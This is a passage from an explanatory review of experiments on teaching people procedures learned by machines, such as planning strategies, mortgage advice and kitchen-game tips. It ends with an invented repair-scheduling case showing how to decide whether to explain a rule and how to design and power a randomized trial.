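People given the model's guide scored higher than those given the interview-based framework because their replies sounded more caring. The replies did not differ significantly in usefulness. The model's guide told people to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, so they could raise their score by following two simple instructions. GPT-4o both wrote the guide and graded the replies, which may also matter, although the researchers compared a sample of its grades with those of experienced tutors. The researchers also excluded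 people who failed a question about the guide they had read. The examples-only group, which had no guide, lost one person out of 100, while the groups with guides lost between 6 and 15. Removing inattentive readers only from the groups with guides would make the guides look more effective.

The guide that worked best had at least eight steps. When the researchers limited GPT-4o's guide to three steps, to match the interview-based framework, people who read it did significantly worse. The shorter version had no step about encouragement, so the missing content probably mattered more than the length.

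## What has worked when people were taught other machine-learned procedures?

Inductive logic programming is only one way for a machine to learn a procedure that people could use. In *reinforcement learning*, a program searches for the actions that earn the most reward in the long run. The result is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every situation. Researchers have turned such policies into feedback, written advice and demonstrations, some of which raised people's scores a great deal. But in several trials the advice stayed on the screen during the test, so the scores measured how well people could follow a procedure, not whether they had learned it.

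### Learning where to look first

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which a spider makes three moves from the centre of a web to its edge. Every location hides a gain or a loss, which the player can reveal by clicking on the location and paying $1 of game money. The first move wins or loses $2 or $4, the second $4 or $8, and the third $24 or $48. Because players have to click to see these amounts, their clicks show how they plan.

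The best strategy is to check the final destinations first and go straight to a +48 as soon as one appears. Even the worst route to a +48 earns 48 − 4 − 8 = 36, as much as the best route to a +24. Each destination has a one in four chance of being a +48, so a player who checks three will find one 58% of the time. If no destination stands out, the player works backward from the best ones until one path looks better than the others. The researchers calculated this strategy from a mathematical model of the game, so strictly speaking the machine did not learn it from examples.

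Players never received the strategy as a written rule. Instead, a program responded to every click during ten practice rounds. After a poor click, it highlighted the locations that the player should have checked and made the player wait for

2 + a × loss seconds

where the loss is the expected value of the best click minus that of the actual click. The researchers set the constant a so that moving without looking at anything cost 42 seconds.

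A second group received feedback only on the direction of the spider's first move, and a third practised without feedback. Everyone then played 20 rounds without any help. A score of 0 means choosing paths at random, and 100 means matching the best strategy or a close approximation to it. The table includes four later experiments with the same three kinds of practice.

| Test | No feedback | Feedback on the move | Feedback on every click |
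|---|---|---|---|
| Same spider game | 77.0 | 73.5 | 94.4 |
| Flight game with five moves | 57.5 | 57.0 | 74.6 |
| Flight game, a day after practice | 57.6 | 49.0 | 81.2 |
| Spider game with equal stakes at every move | 59.0 | 63.0 | 77.2 |
| Planning a road trip | 43.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |

In the first experiment, players who had received feedback on their clicks started with a final destination in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for players who had practised without feedback. This difference statistically accounted for the whole benefit. Feedback on the move probably failed because the program judged the move by all the hidden values. A player could plan perfectly and still be penalised for missing a value that had not been worth paying to see.

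The benefit shrank when the task looked different. In the road-trip task, players looked up hotel prices on the way to a city with an airport, and prices varied most in the airport cities. Before this task, the researchers asked players to describe how the lesson of the spider game could help them plan a road trip. Players who had been trained with feedback on their clicks checked an airport city first in 46.3% of rounds, compared with 39.4% for those who had practiced without feedback. The difference in scores was significant on a one-sided test that the researchers had planned in advance.

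In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it was not especially effective. Callaway and colleagues take this as a sign that people had learned a concrete procedure without gaining insight into the structure of the game.

### Information, penalties and demonstrations

These scores don't establish an explanatory effect in the strict sense, because the comparison groups practised the game without seeing solved examples. People who had watched a few well-planned rounds might have done as well as those who received feedback.

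An experiment by Callaway and colleagues comes closer to isolating what people gain from information about the best strategy. They divided 417 people into four groups. Those who practised without feedback scored 75.8 on the test. Those who only had to wait after a poor click scored 77.7, and those who only saw which click would have been better scored 71.8. Neither result differed significantly from practice alone. People who received both the delay and the information scored 87.5. The researchers conclude that both matter, especially the delay.

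But the penalty also gave people more time to study the answer. The highlighting stayed on the screen for the whole wait, which lasted only one second without a penalty. That may be too short to notice what the highlighted locations have in common. The published confidence intervals imply that full feedback clearly beat information alone (p ≈ 0.004), while its lead over penalties alone was borderline (p ≈ 0.06).

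People can also learn such strategies by watching. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) showed people a few step-by-step demonstrations of how the best strategy reaches a decision. The demonstrations significantly improved people's decisions in two experiments, one of which used a task that violated an assumption behind the algorithm. The demonstrations resemble worked examples, so the result fits the classroom evidence that beginners learn well from seeing each step.

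Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, studied the more realistic problem of choosing which project to pursue. In an experiment with two control conditions, their teaching program also improved people's strategies.

### Written advice for choosing a mortgage

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) put strategies of this kind into words in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*. An earlier version of their method produced a flowchart. People had to think of a click themselves, then check it against the flowchart's conditions to see whether the strategy allowed it. The researchers suspected that a list of steps would be easier to follow.

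To test this, they disguised the planning game as an exercise in entering a passcode and marked the locations with colours. Half of the 42 participants used the flowchart, and the other half read two sentences telling them to click locations marked green and orange until they found a +10, then those marked blue and pink. In the group that read the sentences, 85.2% of clicks followed the strategy, compared with 68.8% in the flowchart group (p = 0.018). The sentence group was also faster, taking 21.0 seconds per round compared with 31.6. Both groups were given the same strategy, so wording alone can make a strategy considerably easier or harder to follow. However, the researchers wrote the two sentences by hand, while their program produced the flowchart.

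They then built an algorithm that turns the flowchart's logic into steps, and tested its advice on 109 people. In one task, people chose the cheapest of three 31-year mortgages after revealing up to three of the nine interest rates. The average rates were:

| Mortgage | Year 1 | Next 5 years | Last 25 years | Average over 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Constant | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
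| Falling | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Someone who looks only at the first year will choose the most expensive loan. The advice was to look at the longest-term rates first and stop after seeing all of them or finding the lowest possible rate. People given this advice chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% without it. On a version of the road trip, similar advice raised the average score from 237 to 276 points, although only about half of people's searches followed it.

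The advice stayed at the top of the screen in red throughout both tasks. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have followed it without understanding why it worked, and that their experiments can't show whether anyone would use the strategy without the advice. The process was also not fully automatic, because the researchers tried several wordings in pilot studies and kept those that people followed best.

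### A single tip for running a kitchen

People may need only one piece of a procedure if it corrects an important mistake. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested this with a game in which players assign jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. The chef cooks quickly but plates slowly, and the server does the reverse. Players often have to decide whether to give a worker an unsuitable job or leave them idle until a better one comes up.

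The researchers recorded several hundred people playing without advice. They also computed the value of every action, which is the total reward a player could expect after taking that action and playing perfectly from then on. For each possible tip, they added up

value of the action the tip recommends − value of the action the player took

over all the situations in which the tip would have applied. They chose the tip with the largest total. The calculation assumes that following a tip doesn't much change which situations come up later, and the researchers found this roughly true.

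In the easier version of the game, with all three workers, the tip was "Chef should never plate". Of the players who received it, 35% found the fastest solution by the final round, compared with 24% of those without a tip. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and the 1,011 players then received one of three tips or no tip. They had four more rounds to adapt.

| Tip | How the researchers chose it | Finishing time compared with no tip | Players with the fastest solution in the last round |
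|---|---|---|---|
| "Server should cook twice" | Largest gain in value | Faster | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Most popular with earlier players | Faster | Under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Action the best policy takes most often | Slower | Under 1% |
| None | – | – | Under 1% |

Players without a tip needed all four rounds to reach the level that players with the first tip reached in one. The third tip did harm even though it was correct, short and easy to follow. It concerns jobs at the end of the game, when little time can be saved, and does nothing about cooking, the real bottleneck. The published version of the paper, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), points out that someone can follow a good tip perfectly and still do worse by making poor decisions afterwards. Part of a correct procedure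 can therefore mislead people even if they remember it perfectly.

Players given the first tip also became more likely to have the server chop once, which is part of the best strategy but was not in any of the tips. Bastani and colleagues see this as evidence that people combined the tip with their own experience. But some of the change may have followed from the tip itself, because a server who cooks twice has less time for other jobs. The tip remained visible in every round, so the trial doesn't show whether players would have remembered it.

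### Trials with small or uncertain effects

In Warren and colleagues' study of blood alcohol, which other researchers later repeated with simulated learners, explanations helped people only slightly. Even the more helpful kind, which showed what would have changed the answer (such as having one drink fewer), raised accuracy on new cases by less than five percentage points. That closed about a ninth of the gap to a perfect score, while feedback on every click closed three-quarters of the gap in the original spider game. As Kenny and colleagues note, the predictions came from the Widmark equation, which scientists already knew. Each explanation also covered a single case, so people still had to work out the general relationship themselves.

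Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people to predict the routes of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that earned points for delivering a package and lost points for every move and for driving through mud. A person who thinks driving through mud loses fewer points than two extra moves will wrongly expect the taxi to take a muddy shortcut. Everyone watched demonstrations, then predicted routes in new layouts and saw the correct route after a mistake. One group also explained their predictions. Another group had to find and explain the error in a wrong route before giving the right one.

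The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly on tests without help, either immediately afterwards (p = 0.53) or a day or so later (p = 0.87). Narayan nevertheless writes in the abstract that studying wrong routes and explaining one's reasoning improved retention. Average scores rose between the two tests in those groups and fell in the comparison group, but the difference in change was far from significant (p = 0.59). Each group started with only 12 to 14 people, so the trial would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, and only 30 people in total took the second test. The comparison group also had demonstrations, practice and feedback, which may have left little room for the extra tasks to help.

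*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations of a teammate's behaviour instead of teaching a procedure. Thirty-eight people cooked soup in a fast video game with a computer-controlled partner. For 24 of them, the partner announced its current job, such as fetching an onion, in text or speech. These players averaged 114 points over four sessions, compared with 125 for the players without announcements (d = −0.51, p = 0.136).

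The averages don't show that players with announcements may have learned faster. They improved by 9.3 points per session and the others by 4.6, although this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). If both groups improved linearly, these rates and averages imply that the gap between them shrank from about 18 points in the first session to 4 in the last. The announcements may have distracted people, who gradually learned to use or ignore them. Some players didn't notice the text until late in the experiment, and others complained that the partner announced one thing and did another. The partner chose its job afresh at every moment, so an announcement could be out of date almost immediately.

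Most of the players were also experienced gamers. Fernandes and Sardinha compare their result with an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues. In that experiment, short status messages helped novices but a full decision tree did not, and experts did worse with explanations. But neither experiment tested people without the explanations, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that people learned less.

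### What did the successful cases have in common?

The table lists the clearest gains. The figures use different scales, so they show how much room people had to improve but not which method was best.

| Task | Procedure | Mental work saved | Feedback during practice | Result without teaching → with it | Help removed for the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider game | Check destinations first | Fewer locations to consider | On every click | 77 → 94 out of 100 | Yes |
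| Spider game with equal stakes | Several conditions, with a complex rule for stopping | Unclear | On every click | 59 → 77 out of 100 | Yes |
| Mortgage | Check long-term rates first | No need to weigh short-term rates | None on how people searched | 47% → 81% correct | No |
| Kitchen without a chef | "Server should cook twice" | Little, since players plan the rest | Finishing time | Under 1% → 19% with the fastest solution | No |

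Most of the successful procedures fit in a sentence or two, but length alone doesn't explain the results. The three tips in the harder kitchen game are each four words long, yet two helped and one did harm. In the spider game with equal stakes, the best strategy is complicated, and only 16.8% of the plans made by people who had received feedback came close to it. Their scores still rose by 18 points. In the Island Game, by contrast, learning only part of a long rule may have lowered people's scores. Feedback on every click may prevent this, because players find out immediately when they apply half a rule in the wrong place.

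The evidence on mental work is thinner because none of these trials measured how hard people had to think before and after learning the procedure. The mortgage task suggests that a procedure can help without reducing the number of steps. Everyone could look at up to three rates, and the advice directed people to the three that mattered most. Under the cognitive window, a rule has to take less mental work to apply than the primitive solution, but that condition may be too strict for tasks in which people's usual method is easy but gives poor results. For example, looking at the first year's interest rate takes hardly any effort, and a better rule can be worth learning even if it takes more.

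It is also hard to say how much people need practice with feedback, because no trial here compared a written rule, feedback and both on a test without help. In the mortgage and kitchen tasks, written advice worked without feedback on each step, but people could reread it at any time. In the spider experiments, people took the test without help, but they were never given a written statement of the strategy. Feedback might therefore be necessary for learning a procedure, or a clear sentence might have taught "check the destinations first" just as well.

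People who start further from the best strategy have more room to improve, but that distance doesn't predict how much they gain. Players without feedback were 23 points short of the maximum in the spider game and about 42 points short in the flight game, yet feedback added 17 points in both. The kitchen tip did have a larger effect on the share of players who found the fastest solution after the chef left, when hardly anyone found it unaided. But the tip, the best strategy and the players' recent experience had also changed, so the trial can't show that the greater distance was the reason.

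People may also be reluctant to try a strategy that they are unlikely to find for themselves. Many players in the kitchen game ignored the tip to have the server cook twice because they had just learned that the server cooks slowly. They more readily followed the less effective tip to have the server cook once, which players without a tip often did anyway. Over the four rounds, the share of players who followed the better tip more than doubled. Some said they had tried it only after their own approach failed.

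## How can one decide whether to explain a learned procedure, and check that it helped?

Before a trial can show whether teaching a new learned rule helps, someone has to decide whether to teach it. Much of that decision depends on facts about the people and the task that are easy to find out. The case below, including all its figures, is invented to illustrate this.

A company hires out farm machinery. At each depot, planners put the day's repair jobs in order for a mechanic who does one job at a time, and the company loses hire fees on every machine until it is repaired. A program has learned this rule for choosing between any two jobs:

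- If only one job has its parts in stock, do that one first.
- If both have their parts, multiply each machine's hourly fee by the other machine's repair time, and start with the machine that has the larger result.

Suppose three machines are waiting and all the parts are in stock.

| Machine | Repair time | Lost fees per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 4 hours | $80 |
| Baler | 2 hours | $60 |
| Mower | 1 hour | $10 |

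Making the baler wait for the tractor would cost 60 × 4 = $240, while making the tractor wait for the baler costs only 80 × 2 = $160, so the baler goes first. In the full order of baler, tractor, mower, the machines are ready after two, six and seven hours, and the company loses $670. Starting with the highest fee or with the shortest job loses $750, and the worst order loses $830. If the worst order scores 0 and the best 100, both simpler methods score 50.

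### Do people need to learn the rule?

If the program is always available, it can print the order, and planners don't need to learn the rule to perform well. If they sometimes have to plan without it, they may need to learn the rule, because relying on the program could leave them less prepared. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar problem in high school mathematics. As Trattner notes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students with unrestricted AI did better than students without AI during practice, but worse once they had to work alone. A version of the AI designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

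Suppose the company's planners sometimes have to work alone. The company should then measure how well they do after studying examples, because an explanation has to improve on that score. Say thirty planners average 60 out of 100 on lists of five jobs, and 70 on new lists after studying eight solved ones. An explanation can then add at most 30 points beyond the examples. If the examples alone had raised the average to 97, the company could skip the explanation.

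It also needs to know how the planners choose. People don't always describe their own methods accurately, so the test should include lists on which different methods give different answers. In the example above, a planner who starts with the tractor is probably going by the fee, and one who starts with the mower is probably going by repair time.

### Does the rule save work?

Some planners try several orders and add up the losses for each. With five jobs, each order takes five multiplications, so four orders take 20. The planner also has to remember the running total and the best total so far.

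If a planner compares every pair of jobs, the program's rule takes just as many multiplications, because five jobs make ten pairs and each pair needs two multiplications. Each comparison also relates four numbers, which is about the limit that Halford and colleagues found. Explaining the rule in this form would save these planners little or nothing.

The planner can instead use a shortcut concept, each machine's hourly fee divided by its repair time, which is 20 for the tractor, 30 for the baler and 10 for the mower. Doing the jobs from the highest number to the lowest always gives the same order as the pairwise rule. Five jobs need five divisions, and after that the planner only compares single numbers. The company could call the result of the division the "fee per repair hour", so that planners can see from the name how to calculate it.

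Other planners start with the highest fee. They do no arithmetic, so even the short version gives them more work. Teaching them the short version may still be worthwhile, as it was with the mortgage advice, but only because it leads to better decisions.

At a depot where every repair takes an hour, the learned rule and the highest-fee method give the same order, so explaining the rule would not save work or improve decisions. Planners who make slips need practice with feedback, and those who forget to check the parts need a written checklist. For long lists, a spreadsheet that sorts the jobs would help more than practice or a checklist.

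A tool can also show people the relevant facts and leave the decision to them. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment modelled on matching research papers to reviewers. People who saw standard explanations of a model's scores made worse decisions than people who saw only the scores, even though most of those shown explanations thought the highlighted text was helpful. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model, led to better decisions than either. The repair company could likewise print the fee per repair hour on each job card.

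### What if the rule is too long?

Suppose the full rule also covers overtime and a crane that several jobs share. The company could split the rule into lessons, with practice after each. Planners may remember only one lesson, so each should be safe to follow by itself. The check for parts is safe, but a planner who remembered only "Group the jobs that need the crane" might put several low-fee jobs ahead of the tractor.

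Planners could also practise calculating the fee per repair hour before they put jobs in order. In the fruit trial, people who learned to merge first were better at sorting, but they had also practised sorting more recently, so teaching a component first is a reasonable guess. Instructions for rare exceptions can stay on a card by the desk, since planners gain little from memorising one they use twice a year.

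### How should the company test the explanation?

The company should decide at random which planners receive the explanation and which study only examples. If planners chose for themselves, the most motivated might all choose the explanation. Bloom (2006) points out in *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research* that random assignment removes systematic differences like this between the groups and makes it possible to calculate how large a difference chance could produce.

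Both groups should study for the same time. While one group reads the explanation, the other can work through extra solved lists. The trial shows whether the explanation is a better use of that time than more examples.

The groups should also go through the same changes between the lesson and the test. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group had an AI assistant in a sidebar until just before the final problems. Losing it could have lowered their scores by disrupting them, so the researchers gave the comparison group a sidebar of problems they had already seen solved, and removed it too.

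Planners need to take the test on new lists, without notes or the program, and the correct answers must not all follow one simple pattern. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) discusses a study of 289 medical students in which the correct answer to every case testing a hidden diagnostic rule was "positive". Students could score higher either by recognising the rule or by saying "positive" more often. Similarly, if the correct order always put the shortest job first, a planner who looked only at repair times would seem to have learned something about fees.

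The company should test planners right after the lesson and again a week or more later. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) report that telling learners about their errors more often can improve performance during training yet lower it on a later test. A benefit can also emerge later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports an experiment with 211 American undergraduates. Students who had studied with AI wrote essays that were hardly better at first, but a week later, when everyone wrote without AI, their essays were better in style and relevance. They also scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an immediate test without AI, and 5.1 points higher about a week later.

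The first test also gives the planners practice, which might help one group more than the other. To check this, the company could randomly choose some planners in each group to take only the later test.

The company should score accuracy, speed and the number of steps separately, because a score for the final order alone, as in the fruit trial, can't show whether people have become more efficient. It should also name one main score in advance, because three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive.

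The analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, including planners who didn't read the explanation. Suppose the group offered the explanation scores three points higher, but only 60% of its members read it. If the others were unaffected, the readers gained five points on average. But the company can only offer the explanation, not make planners read it, so it should weigh the three-point gain against the cost.

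### How many people does the trial need?

The answer depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting, which in economic terms, according to Bloom, is the smallest effect that would pay for itself. Suppose the explanation costs $320 per planner to write and teach. To recover that in 50 working days, the company needs a gain of $6.40 a day per planner. If the best and worst orders typically differ by $160 a day, each point on the 100-point test is worth $1.60, so the explanation has to raise scores by four points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 0.2 standard deviations.

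It also helps to ask whether such an average is realistic. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with how the effect might vary between people. If half the planners gain ten points, 40% gain nothing because they already have a good method, and 10% get confused and lose ten, the average gain is 5 − 1 = 4 points. An average gain of ten points would require nearly everyone to benefit.

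For a trial with an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, the smallest detectable difference in standard deviations is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The square root is the standard error. An estimate has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, 80% of trials will produce a significant estimate, which gives the total of 2.8.

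| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit trial, with and without explanations | 40 and 39 | 0.63 |
| Circuit trial, model-written explanations and examples only | 62 and 40 | 0.57 |
| Repair company | 392 and 392 | 0.20 |

MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate can be significant even if it is only about 70% as large as the figure in the last column. For the fruit trial, that is about 0.44. But if the true benefit were 0.16, the average for adding explanations to worked examples, a trial of this size could find a significant benefit only by overestimating it almost threefold. Small trials can therefore miss a real benefit or exaggerate it.

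The company needs fewer planners per group if it tests them before the lesson. By Bloom's formula, 196 per group are enough if the earlier scores account for half of the variation in the later ones.

But planners who work together may share the explanation, so the company might have to assign whole depots to one lesson or the other. Planners in the same depot tend to score alike, so each extra planner there adds less information. If each depot has five planners and 10% of the variation in scores is between depots, the company needs 1.4 times as many people, or about 550 per group without the earlier test.

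### What does a non-significant result show?

Suppose the company can recruit only 100 planners for each group. Those who read the explanation average 74, and those who studied only examples average 73. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8 points. The one-point difference is therefore far from significant, but it is compatible with a true benefit of five points and with a small harm.

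Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an *equivalence test* can show that it is too small to matter if researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter.

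The company has already chosen a threshold of four points, so it tests whether the results are incompatible with a benefit of four points or more, and separately whether they are incompatible with a harm of that size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, it can treat the two lessons as equivalent. It can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, lies entirely between −4 and 4.

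| Planners per group | Observed difference | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | −3.7 to 5.7 | Inconclusive |
| 500 | 1 point | −1.1 to 3.1 | Too small to matter |

To test against a four-point benefit, the company subtracts 4 from the observed difference and divides by the standard error. With 100 planners per group, this gives (1 − 4)/2.8, or about −1.1, which is not significant because the threshold is −1.65 or lower. With 500 per group, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the same one-point difference gives −2.4, so the company can reject a benefit of four points or more and save its money.

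A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the researchers care only about differences of at least half a point. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group, the difference is significantly greater than zero and significantly smaller than half a point.

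Equivalence tests need large samples. Lakens calculates that, if the true effect is zero, a trial needs 429 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction. When researchers have no practical reason to choose a particular limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have enough participants to detect. This gives small trials wide limits. With 40 people per group, the limit would be more than 0.6 standard deviations, and researchers could call two lessons equivalent even if one had a benefit several times the usual size. They can avoid this by setting the limit at the smallest benefit that would justify the time and money the explanation takes.

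In the fruit trial, Ai and colleagues counted a non-significant difference in merging scores as confirmation of their prediction. But even if the two averages had been identical, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from about −0.37 to 0.37 standard deviations. The trial could therefore have ruled out a large benefit, but not a benefit of 0.16 standard deviations.

### When is an explanation worth giving for other reasons?

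If the trial finds no benefit, the company may still want to explain the rule, because people can use an explanation in ways that don't require them to be able to put five jobs in order. A farmer who has booked the mower might ask why its repair always comes last, and learn that the rule counts only the hire fees the company loses. The farmer can then object that cut hay is rotting in the field, which costs far more than $10 an hour. A depot manager who knows which figures the rule uses can notice that the tractor's fee is two years out of date.

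Reading a rule can also expose mistakes in it. For example, a mechanic might notice that the rule doesn't account for whether a machine is dangerous to leave in the yard. In the circuit trial, the researchers checked the top-scoring explanations and found that some ignored the structure of the circuit.

These purposes call for different explanations. To contest a decision, the farmer needs the figures for the mower and why they put it last, but doesn't need practice lists. An auditor needs the whole rule, including the rare exceptions that the company left out of the lesson to make it easier to learn. Michie's steel mill operators mainly needed to know when to override the automatic system and when to leave it alone.

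The company should test these uses too. Chen and Talwalkar describe fraud analysts who reviewed online purchases using a model's scores. Three popular kinds of explanation did not improve their decisions over seeing the score alone, even though explanations are commonly given to help experts judge when to follow a model. To test whether an explanation helps people find mistakes, the company could put wrong fees into some of the lists and compare how many of these errors planners catch with and without the explanation. It should also count objections to correct lists, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything will help them catch more errors without helping them tell good decisions from bad ones.
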